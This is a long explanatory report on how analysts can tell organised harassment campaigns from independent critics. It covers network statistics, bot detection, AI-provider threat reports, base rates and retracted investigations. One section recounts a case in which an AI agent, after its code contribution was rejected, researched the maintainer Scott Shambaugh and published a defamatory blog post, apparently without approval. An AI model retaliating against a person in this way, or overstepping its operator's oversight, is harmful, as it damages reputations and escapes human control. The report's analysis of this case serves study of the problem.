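For groups smaller than √n, however, the conjecture covers only very weak signals. For stronger signals, "hard" means only that the sum test and the spectral test both fail, and someone may yet invent a better test.

### Starting with the target's own repliers

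Iannucci and colleagues studied political operations, so applying their formulas to harassment is only an illustration. The formulas are also approximations that become exact only for very large networks.

Suppose an organiser runs 50 accounts against a reporter better known than Pell. An analyst who examines 10,000 accounts active on the reporter's subject can't detect the group if μ is below about 0.47, and detection becomes easy only at about 2.0. If she examines only the 500 accounts that have replied to the reporter, and all 50 are among them, both boundaries fall to between 0.28 and 0.29, so the hard regime between them almost disappears.

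With the sum test, a group of fifty accounts is harder to detect when it sits among more accounts. The fifty form 1,225 pairs, so a signal of 0.29 per pair adds about 355 to the total score. Among 500 accounts there are 124,750 pairs, and chance makes their total vary with a standard deviation of about 353, roughly the size of the signal. Among 10,000 accounts there are nearly 50 million pairs and the standard deviation is about 7,070, so an extra 355 would be too small to detect.

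| Coordinating accounts | Accounts examined | Impossible below | Easy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 34 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

In the third row, half the organiser's accounts never reply to the reporter and do something else, such as filing false reports. The analyst loses these accounts when she narrows the search, but detection still becomes easy at less than half the signal she would have needed among 10,000 accounts. The last row roughly matches Pell's case, if the group of twelve is real, but the formulas are only a rough guide at that size. When the researchers compared the first formula with an exact calculation on their own data, the exact value was between 0.54 and 1.10 times the approximate one, with the largest errors for groups of fewer than ten.

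Narrowing the search from 10,000 accounts to 500 would not make a typical group detectable. Under the account-activity model, the mean signal for replies to the same person was 0.062, which is in the impossible regime at both sizes. The highest signal, 0.55, would move from the hard regime to the easy one. Even then, the 50 accounts would raise the total by only about 1.9 standard deviations, so a sum test with its cut-off halfway between the expected totals with and without the group would be wrong about 17% of the time.

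Replies to the same person were also the weakest of the seven types of action that the researchers measured. Under the same null model, the mean signal was 1.61 for reposting the same post, 0.85 for sharing the same link, 0.65 for using the same hashtag and 0.56 for mentioning the same account, compared with 0.29 for replies. The signal varied widely between operations, and for mentions it ranged from slightly below zero to 7.34. The analyst should therefore use replies to decide which accounts to examine, and then look at what else those accounts do.

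Pote and colleagues, who studied reply attacks, similarly suggest that targets can serve as "sensors" for finding influence operations. But the groups they studied were often small. The median attacked post received eight coordinated replies. If eight accounts had sent those replies and the analyst was examining 500 repliers, detection would become easy only when μ reached about 3.2.

Pell's analyst can't calculate μ and look up the answer either, because she would first have to know who was in the group. The researchers could measure μ because Twitter had told them which accounts belonged to each operation.

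### Dense groups turn up almost everywhere

Iannucci and colleagues tried finding the tightest group in the data and measuring its signal instead, and their results are a strong reason not to do this.

The researchers analyzed 199 layers, each covering either one type of action in one operation or all types together. In each layer, a program repeatedly dropped the account whose removal most raised the average score of those remaining, then returned the densest group it found. The researchers then shuffled the scores among pairs of accounts 100 times and reran the program after each shuffle. They counted a result as statistically significant if the real group was denser than nearly all the groups from the shuffled data.

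Under the account-activity model, 51 layers fell in the impossible regime, where detection shouldn't work, and 107 fell in the easy regime, where it should. The program found a significantly dense group in 47 (92%) of the impossible layers and 105 (98%) of the easy ones. The groups it found in the impossible layers had a median F1 score of 0 when compared with the actual operations, so the typical group contained almost none of the operation's accounts.

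The regimes are not exact. In 15 of the 51 layers classed as impossible, the program's group contained more operation accounts than a random group of the same size plausibly would. The same was true of the spectral method's group in 18 layers. Chance alone would account for two or three. One likely reason for the excess is that the formulas assume the analyst has tested every pair. Many real pairs have no items in common and so add no noise, which can make a group easier to detect than the formulas predict.

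When the researchers combined all types of action, the spectral method mostly returned the wrong people. The median share of operation accounts in the groups it returned was between 4% and 22%, depending on the null model. Yet these groups had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operations'. Ordinary users evidently form tighter groups than real campaigns do. Pell's newsroom might be one such group if an analyst searched the whole town.

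The shuffling test misses this because it compares the data with a world in which nobody has friends, colleagues or shared interests. Comparing suspects with similar ordinary accounts is better, but the analyst has to select from both in the same way. If she picks the twelve most similar accounts out of Pell's 34, she should also pick the twelve most similar out of each control group of 34. Otherwise, she will have selected only the suspects for their similarity.

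### Combining several types of action

If a group coordinates in several ways, an analyst can add up the evidence. Suppose it coordinates in M modalities, with the same signal μ in each, and the scores are independent. Adding the M scores for each pair multiplies the signal by M but the noise by only √M, so every boundary falls by a factor of √M. With seven modalities, the boundary of 0.47 would fall to about 0.18. A group that is undetectable in each modality alone could be detectable in the combined data.

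Real operations gained much less. In the typical operation, a pair of accounts had items in common in an average of only 1.34 of the seven modalities, so combining modalities usually added little. Members also took part in different activities. Some might repost together while others shared links, and combining the two diluted the stronger signal with the weaker one.

Combining modalities placed more operations in the easy regime, 18 of 26 under the account-activity model, but every one of them was already easy in at least one modality by itself. Mathematically, several undetectable signals can add up to a detectable one, but that didn't happen in any of the 26 operations under any of the four null models. Members also became harder to identify. When the researchers told a program how many accounts to look for, its median F1 score was 0.64 in the easy single-modality layers but only 0.12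 or 0.29 in the combined data, depending on the method of combining. The comparison is slightly unfair, because in the combined data the program had to find almost the whole operation among more accounts.

Combining evidence would be even less likely to help Pell. The method adds up evidence about the same pair of accounts, but her critics used different names on the social media platform and the bookseller's site. Unless someone can match the names, the nine reviews add nothing to the scores of the 34 accounts.

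### What two accounts share, and what the tests leave out

The theory also assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent, but pairs that share a member have related scores. For example, a resident who always replies within minutes of Pell's posts will look close to everyone else who replies quickly. Another assumption is that there is a single group whose members all coordinate equally, but a real organiser might run several separate clusters.

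The scores also measure only timing. If two accounts share the same twenty obscure links months apart, the choice of links is suspicious, but the test gives it no weight. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) ignore timing and instead calculate how similar two accounts' links, hashtags or reposts would be by chance, given how active the accounts are and how popular the items are.

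How strongly similarity between accounts suggests coordination depends heavily on how active the accounts are. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same cosine similarity in their hashtags, about 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold would have flagged both pairs or neither. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because people who use hundreds of hashtags inevitably use many of the same ones.

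The best version of this method had an average AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is guessing) across nine operations. It was nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation, but on one Iranian operation six of the eight versions scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. The method also requires each account to have at least ten relevant posts and ten different items that enough other accounts also used, and only 124 of the 699 accounts in one Chinese operation qualified.

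Both studies depend on the same collection of labelled operations, which has limited control data. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) chose as controls people who had used an operation's hashtags on the same dates. They kept up to 100 posts for each control, while the records of operation accounts can cover years. They warn that some controls may be coordinating for other reasons. For example, a spammer promoting a cryptocurrency would be labelled an ordinary user, so a method that caught the spammer would be marked as producing a false positive.

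The difference in the length of the records may have made detection look better than it is. If two accounts share a link an hour apart, that gap is remarkably short in data covering three years of their activity but unremarkable in data covering a single day. Operation accounts could therefore look more synchronised than the controls simply because researchers had more of their posts. Iannucci and colleagues suspect something like this because the crude uniform-account model identified operations best. With that model, the spectral method had a median F1 score of 0.40 across all the single-modality layers, compared with 0.24 with the more realistic account-activity model.

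Another explanation they offer is that these operations made little effort to imitate the timing of ordinary users. Twitter may have missed operations that tried harder, so researchers can't say how often their methods would find an organiser who leaves days between one account's insult and the next.

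## Automated accounts and AI-written attacks

If software ran the accounts, one person could send Joan Pell hostile replies for a year with very little work, so her analyst might start with a bot detector, a program that estimates whether an account is automated. Researchers designed many of these detectors to catch crude automation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed some of the signs these detectors relied on but left others almost unchanged.

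### The signs that language models weaken

Repeated text used to be one of the easiest signs of coordination to check. Someone who wanted twelve accounts to accuse Pell of taking bribes had to write twelve versions of the accusation or copy one, and an analyst could find copies with a simple search. A language model can now write twelve versions within seconds. Repeated text is still worth investigating, but its absence is now very weak evidence against coordination.

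Sparse profiles have also become less useful as a warning sign. A new account with no photograph or biography used to look suspicious, though many shy people have accounts like that. Software can now generate a photograph, a biography and months of small talk.

Regular timing has remained a more reliable sign of automation, because it depends on the program that schedules the posts, not the one that writes them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a detector for accounts run by language models, reports that these accounts often still post, repost or reply many times within short intervals. The detector also measures how much a file-compression program can shrink an account's sequence of actions. If R stands for a reply and S for a shared link, RSRSRSRSRS shrinks to "RS five times", while a person's more varied sequence has no such short description.

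Both measures need plenty of activity, though, which the accounts in a slow campaign may not provide.

### How well detectors do

Text was already an unreliable sign of automated accounts in 2023, when Yang and Menczer studied a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from the Observatory on Social Media, reports that the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another. They promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news sites and spread harmful comments. The best classifiers for AI-written text at the time couldn't tell them from human accounts, but their coordination patterns still made them detectable. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the classifier results are out of date. The finding about coordination is of limited help to Pell, because an organiser's accounts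 could all attack her without ever interacting with one another.

Short messages are especially hard to classify. A text detector adds up many small clues in the choice of words, much as the cumulative-sum test adds up small monthly excesses. Suppose each word adds 0.02 points of evidence on average, on the same logarithmic scale as before. The detector would need about 230 words to reach 100-to-1 evidence that a machine wrote the text. A 15-word insult would provide only 0.3 points, or odds of about 1.35 to 1. The analyst could pool all 41 replies to get more words, but only by assuming that they have the same author, which is what she is trying to find out.

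Detectors can also look at the whole account. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) included a detector that shows a language model a few labelled examples, then asks it to judge whether an account is a bot. On Twibot-20, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, 73% of the accounts it flagged were bots, and it found 62% of the bots. On the older Cresci-2017 collection, the figures were 58% and 46%.

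The detector's overall accuracy on the older collection was 81%. The published figures imply that only about 22% of those accounts were bots, so labeling every account human would have been about 78% accurate. Both collections predate ChatGPT, so the results can't show how well the method would find accounts run by a modern language model.

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) addresses that problem by training detectors on TwiBot-22, a newer Twitter collection, and testing them on simulated accounts run by language models. Testing on unfamiliar bots is sensible because a real organiser won't supply training examples. In one simulation, 1,000 of these accounts interact for 50 rounds, and the researchers add 1,000 human accounts for comparison. However, simulated accounts may differ from an organiser's, and an even mix of bots and humans makes a detector look more reliable than it would be among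 Pell's critics.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh has published unusually detailed evidence about the case in which an AI agent attacked him after he rejected its code. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also went by MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) considered the proposal clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which suggested the use of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

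Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The account responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. The agent had researched him, and its posts mixed what it found with obvious factual errors.

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of to his account or the original discussion. The figure is rough because he based it only on comments he happened to see.

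Then the news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It later admitted that an AI tool had invented them and withdrew the article. If Shambaugh had kept a list like Pell's, it would have contained a personal attack and, days later, false quotations in a major publication. The second incident happened because of the first, but nobody had coordinated them.

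Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it. The records came from GitHub, the site where programmers had been discussing the code. Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

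This is strong evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have had to sleep. It is much weaker evidence about who chose to attack Shambaugh, because an operator could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at any point. Shambaugh thought the timing was good evidence that the agent had acted autonomously, but accepted that its operator might have directed the attack.

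He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, a method analysts sometimes use to guess where an account's owner lives. Much of the activity was a response to other people, so he concluded that the plot probably showed when American users were awake.

### Who was responsible for the attack

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, blog about its work and set itself scheduled reminders to check for replies. When the agent told the operator about a comment, the answer was usually something like "you respond, dont ask me".

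The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they told the agent to act more professionally only afterwards. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not "stand down" when it was right, and not be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone, and Shambaugh noted that it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

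On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The speed of the research and writing suggested that the agent acted on its own, as did the blog and tools it already had. The agent's posts had the usual features of AI prose, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which made a deliberate prank less likely.

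But most of this evidence concerns who wrote the words. An operator who typed "write something about how unfair he was" would have left the same polished prose, plain apostrophes and record of activity. The apology is consistent with an agent acting alone, but also with an operator frightened by the reaction. The operator was anonymous and might have invented the personality file, and Shambaugh had no logs of the private messages.

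Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote each line, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality file. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thought the most likely explanation was that the operator had written some combative lines and the agent had added others.

Other people doubted that the agent had acted alone. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could know that it had without seeing the prompt, and that the human operator was responsible in any case. A reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts, and suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent. Shambaugh's personal estimate of 75% is reasonable, but the instructions that could settle the matter are private. The operator had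 also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could have reconstructed everything that happened.

What to call the attack depends on whether the operator ordered it. If the operator did, someone planned a hostile act against Shambaugh. If not, the attack came from neither an independent critic nor an organiser, and an investigator looking for a person with a grudge against him might never find one.

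The case offers limited evidence about slow campaigns, because the agent made one open attack under one name and sent its target the link. It shows that software could research a private person and publish a long attack with little supervision from its operator, but not that an agent would pursue someone for a year or divide its attacks among many accounts. This agent did have scheduled reminders and files that preserved its memory between sessions, so it had some of what it would need for a longer campaign.

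In a comment on Shambaugh's post, a reader calling herself Miss Kitty described something closer to Pell's situation. She wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had deleted a social media page because of them. She gave no evidence of how many bots there were or who controlled them.

### What OpenAI saw from inside

Companies that provide language models can sometimes learn how an operation works because its staff use the models for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. One status report claimed that 300 operators worked on such operations in a single province. Others described thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

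OpenAI checked the user's claims against public posts where it could. The user described a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. In 2023, the broadcaster Voice of America reported that a rumour like this had spread that August. OpenAI also found an account on X (formerly Twitter), named after Jie's supposed funeral committee, that had posted an obituary at the time. OpenAI couldn't establish who ran the account, but the match makes the user's description more credible.

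Another case resembles the suspension of Pell's account. The user claimed that operators had posted abuse under the tweets of a dissident named Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account, but it couldn't confirm whether anyone had sent the complaints or whether they had caused the restriction. Pell should check whether she had been answering an abusive stranger shortly before her suspension, though only the platform can tell her who reported her.

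The operators' success is hard to judge from their own reports. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. The posts failed if the aim was to persuade the public, but low engagement doesn't show that harassment failed, because a target can still see a hostile reply that nobody shares. According to some of the status reports, dissidents had become less active or given up altogether. The writers had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their superiors, but OpenAI warned against dismissing these claims.

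OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several social media platforms and managing interactions on them. The accounts also used it to extract usernames, format data for spreadsheets, and write posts and work reports. Before any posts appear, a request for such code may show a provider that someone is building a network of accounts.

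In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in online publications. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

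OpenAI rates the reach of such operations from 1 to 6. It gave the comments a 2 and the articles a 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This suggests that a false story in a real publication might damage Pell's reputation more than hundreds of comments would. But these were geopolitical campaigns, and two letters to the right editor could hurt a local reporter without reaching the public.

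OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. They were much less automated than the AI swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predicted in a 2026 paper in *Science*. OpenAI's reports mostly describe people using AI for writing, translation and administration.

OpenAI's cases can't show how rare swarms are, because OpenAI sees only what happens on its own systems. The Chinese user's reports mentioned models that operators ran on their own computers, where no provider could monitor them. ChatGPT refused when the same user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If OpenAI found no trace of a campaign against Pell,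 that would be only weak evidence that none existed.

### Evidence that survives fluent writing

A language model can't change an account's creation date or past activity, even if it improves the account's posts. OpenAI found five accounts on the social network Bluesky that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on December 5, 2024. The shared date suggests that someone made them as a batch, whereas a single impersonator could be a prankster.

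Pell's analyst can run the same check on the 34 hostile accounts. If their owners had joined independently, on random days over ten years, the chance that at least two joined on the same day would be about one in seven, and the chance that at least five did would be roughly one in 600 million. But people join social networks in waves, after a news event or an advertising campaign, so she should compare the dates with those of ordinary local accounts before drawing a conclusion.

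An account's old activity can link campaigns that seem unrelated. OpenAI found an X account that in January 2025 had posted nine replies, including insults and accusations of spying, to a tweet by Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. It then posted nothing until November 19, when it began attacking Takaichi with a rare hashtag from the campaign described in the status report. The account's history connected the two episodes, which a search for accounts acting within a day of each other could not have done.

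An account may have changed hands, so a long history doesn't prove that its current owner is genuine. One Facebook page in a Russian-linked operation was named Kenya Watchtower, but its public record showed that it had once been called Farmtown5. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators had acquired the page from an unrelated supplier.

Accounts may also share infrastructure, such as an internet connection, a device, a recovery phone number or a payment card. Platforms hold most of this information, and it can link accounts even when their writing styles differ. It can also mislead, since everyone in a library or newsroom may use the same connection. The Russian and Iranian operators in the October report used VPNs, which hide a user's location, so an IP address may also point to the wrong country.

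An AI provider's logs can reveal connections between accounts that aren't visible in their posts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. An outsider comparing the wording might have seen only six people with similar opinions. OpenAI could use its logs to trace the tweets to the same request, although it couldn't confirm how the text had reached the accounts.

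Operators also make mistakes when they try to hide their use of AI. Some people regard frequent dashes as a sign of AI writing, and one Russian-linked operator sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave them out. An article from that operation appeared on a Ghanaian news site with its dashes deleted and not replaced, which garbled the sentences. The operation's supposed expert, Dr Manuel Godsin, claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

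### Why automation doesn't settle the question

Proof that software wrote the messages would not show that Pell faces a campaign. A resident who struggles to write formal letters might ask a chatbot to turn a sincere complaint about her reporting into a letter to an editor. Another resident might do the same six months later and get some of the same phrases. An unusual phrase in both letters used to be good evidence of a single author, but now it may only mean that two people used the same chatbot.

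Organisers don't need automation either. The eBay team wrote its own abuse, and the Chinese status reports describe hundreds of human operators even though AI was available to them. The retired builder could also do without it, since typing 41 short replies in a year would take him perhaps an hour or two.

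## How often an alarm is wrong

Suppose a newspaper union has a test for organised campaigns, and the test flags Joan Pell. The test catches 90% of real campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of people who face none. Pell can't conclude from these two figures that she is almost certainly a target, because her chance of being one also depends on the base rate, the share of people the union tests who really face a campaign.

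### From an alarm to a probability

Write C for "there is a campaign", N for "there is no campaign" and E for a piece of evidence, such as an alarm. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E)

P(N | E) = P(N) × P(E | N) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to estimate:

P(C | E) / P(N | E) = [P(C) / P(N)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | N)]

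This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds of a campaign after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is with a campaign than without one. For an alarm, that ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The union's test has a ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90.

Suppose a platform runs this test on a million users, and 1 in 10,000 of them is the target of a campaign. The union runs it on 1,000 people whom a caseworker referred after a careful first check, and 1 in 5 of them is a target.

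| | Platform screens everyone | Union tests referred cases |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Real targets | 100 | 200 |
| Real targets flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Other people flagged | 9,999 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 95.7% |

On the platform, the odds that a person faces a campaign are 1 to 9,999 before an alarm and about 1 to 111 after it, so a flagged person almost certainly faces none. The test is equally good in the union, but the odds there start at 1 to 4 and rise to 22.5 to 1, so a flagged member almost certainly does face a campaign.

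The union's result depends on the caseworker using something other than what the test measures. If both use the spacing of replies, people who passed the first check by coincidence will tend to pass the second for the same reason, and the false positive rate among referred cases will be well above 1%.

A negative result is also less reliable for the union than for the platform. Of the 812 people the union's test clears, 20 are real targets, or about 1 in 41. Among the people the platform clears, about 1 in 99,000 is a target.

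Nobody knows how often reporters who suspect a campaign are right, so Pell's analyst should try several base rates. If 1 in 1,000 is right, an alarm from this test means an 8% chance of a campaign. At 1 in 100 the chance is 48%, and at 1 in 20 it is 83%. Two careful people could see the same alarm and disagree about whether Pell is probably a target, only because they assume different base rates.

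In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made this argument about programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small network with a million activity records a day and two daily break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector catches every trace and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are.

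The share of alarms that are real depends much less on how many break-ins a detector misses than on its false alarm rate. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of the traces. The same is true of the platform's test. Catching every campaign instead of 90% of them would raise the share of real alarms from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 8.3%.

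Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but his conclusion holds for any network where break-ins are rare. He also expected a security officer who kept getting false alarms to start ignoring all alarms. A police officer who has heard many mistaken reports of plots may likewise ignore the next caller, even if the caller is right.

### Ruling out chance is not enough

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and analysts who suspect a campaign tend to compare it with chance. Suppose twenty people insult a reporter within an hour. The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 reporters, including a guess at how likely such an hour is in a given month under each explanation.

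| Explanation | Reporters it applies to | Chance of such an hour | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised campaign | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Undirected pile-on | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| Unconnected critics | 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 |

The burst is 2,500 times as probable under a campaign as under unconnected critics, but only 1.25 times as probable under a campaign as under a pile-on. Of the roughly 20.6 reporters who would have such an hour, 2.5, or 12%, face a campaign and 87% face a pile-on, so a campaign is still unlikely even though the burst practically rules out unconnected critics.

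The apparent cooperation between governments on Twitter disappeared for a similar reason when researchers compared the accounts with those of ordinary people interested in the same events. In Pell's case, the main alternative to rule out is a long-running grudge in a neighbourhood group. Shared opinions, shared links and bad temper are about as likely under a grudge as under an organiser, so they barely change the odds between the two.

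A test's false positive rate depends on the people being tested. It could be 1% among people whom hardly anyone discusses and 30% among people in the middle of a public dispute, who are the most likely to ask for the test.

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) reports a similar result for a program meant to separate state-backed campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities, including the US Congress and the UK Parliament, whose members also coordinate. When the program had already seen other activity by the same campaigns and communities, 98.5% of its alarms were correct. That fell to 60% when both were new to it, and to 28% when the data had two campaigns for every 18 legitimate communities instead of five for every 15. The lower base rate doesn't fully explain the last drop, because the program also had fewer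 campaigns to learn from.

The researchers examined the ten days on which the program most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. On two days, Congress was reacting to a presidential speech or an emergency declaration, and on another, Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. They couldn't link the other seven to any event. Those days had fairly little coordinated activity, so the program can raise a false alarm even when a community is fairly quiet.

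### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence is correct only if the pieces are independent of each other under each explanation.

Suppose 50% of campaigns against local reporters push a link to a hostile blog post. When there is no campaign, hostile replies contain such a link 10% of the time, so the link has a likelihood ratio of 50/10, or 5. An unusual phrase, such as "bought and paved for", appears at the same rates and so also has a ratio of 5. Pell's hostile replies contain both the link and the phrase, so her analyst multiplies 5 by 5 and gets a combined ratio of 25.

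But the phrase is the headline of the blog post. Anyone who shares the link is likely to repeat it, organiser or not. If 90% of the cases with the link also have the phrase, whether or not there is a campaign, then both clues appear together in 45% of campaigns and 9% of other cases. The ratio is still 5. The correct rule for two clues, A and B, is:

P(A and B | C) / P(A and B | N) = [P(A | C) / P(A | N)] × [P(B | A and C) / P(B | A and N)]

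The last factor measures how much B adds once A is known. Here it is 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the phrase adds nothing. If the odds of a campaign were 1 to 20 beforehand, the mistaken calculation gives a probability of 56%, and the correct one gives 20%.

The same mistake is easy to make with experts and news reports. Three bot detectors trained on the same accounts tend to make the same errors, so three high scores may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Five newspapers that quote one company's analysis are one piece of evidence.

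### Bot scores

For years, many studies of automated accounts relied on Botometer, a program from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts by how automated they looked. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it on 4,134 accounts in English and German that they already knew to be either bots or humans. They collected scores for three months and found that Botometer distinguished bots from humans imprecisely, particularly in German. Scores also changed over time, so the same person could be classified as human in one month and a bot in another, even with a cautious threshold.

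In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil closely examined hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that malicious operators use to manipulate opinion. They found no social bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways.

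That is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts if such bots are rare. Their definition was narrow, though, and wouldn't count an openly automated weather account. A reader can also mistake a well-disguised bot for a person. Both papers tested a tool from before ChatGPT, so their error rates don't apply directly to current detectors. Pell's analyst would do better to open the flagged accounts and read them, which many of the earlier researchers apparently hadn't done.

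### The Hamilton 68 list

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard of the topics and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how the accounts were chosen. The group started with openly pro-Russian users, people who spread stories in step with Russian state media, and apparent bots that boosted similar accounts. It then used software to pick out the accounts most involved in each network. The group believed its list was "at least 98 percent accurate", which would leave up to 12 irrelevant accounts, and it kept the names secret.

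The 98% referred to whether an account was linked to Russian influence efforts, knowingly or not. So the list could correctly include an American who sincerely liked Russian state television and shared its stories. Many journalists and politicians still treated the list as a measure of what Russian bots were doing.

Twitter staff worked out which accounts were on the list and checked them. According to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published on Racket News, only 36 of 644 accounts had registered in Russia, and staff considered most of the others "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Daily Dot reported that Yoel Roth, later Twitter's head of trust and safety, wanted to denounce the project publicly.

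The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had repeatedly told people the list contained real users and that many were not in Russia. This is true, and its original methodology includes the same warning. But the Alliance also said in its reply that the team did not individually review or verify all the accounts, while the methodology mentions a manual review of the final list. Both statements can be accurate if the team skimmed the list for obvious errors, but that would be weak support for a figure of 98%.

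Twitter's count of 36 accounts registered in Russia also doesn't measure how many accounts Russia controlled, because a Russian operator posing as an American would try not to register there. The staff's judgement that most of the users were genuine is more informative, but the published emails don't give an error rate for that either.

The group had sensible reasons for keeping the list secret, including the risk of publicly naming an innocent person, but the secrecy made the dispute hard to resolve. Nobody on the list could object, and no outsider could count the mistakes until Twitter, which had the data to identify the accounts, did its own check. The group closed the dashboard in December 2018.

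### The Tek Fog investigation

In January 2022 the Indian news site The Wire published three articles alleging that the social media team of the Bharatiya Janata Party, India's ruling party, used a secret app named Tek Fog to automate reposts, take over inactive WhatsApp accounts and keep a database of private citizens for targeted harassment. According to Scroll.in's *Editors Guild retracts Tek Fog remarks* (2022), the Editors Guild of India cited the articles when it asked the Supreme Court to order an investigation into the harassment of women journalists.

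The articles lost credibility because of a different story. In October 2022 The Wire reported that Instagram removed any post that the head of the party's social media team complained about. Meta said the supporting documents were fabricated, and two security experts whom The Wire had cited as endorsing its checks denied taking part. In a statement on October 23, The Wire (2022) admitted that its investigators could not authenticate two of the emails involved. Only one person, a reporter, had met the original source, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wire pledges transparency as it reviews its Meta coverage* (2022).

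The Wire retracted the Meta stories and later said that a member of its reporting team had deceived it. It also took down the Tek Fog articles, because one of their writers had worked on the technical side of the Meta coverage. Scroll.in describes the Tek Fog articles as retracted, but the notice on The Wire's *Here's What the Tek Fog App Can Do* (2022) refers only to removal pending an internal review. The Editors Guild withdrew its references to the articles within the week.

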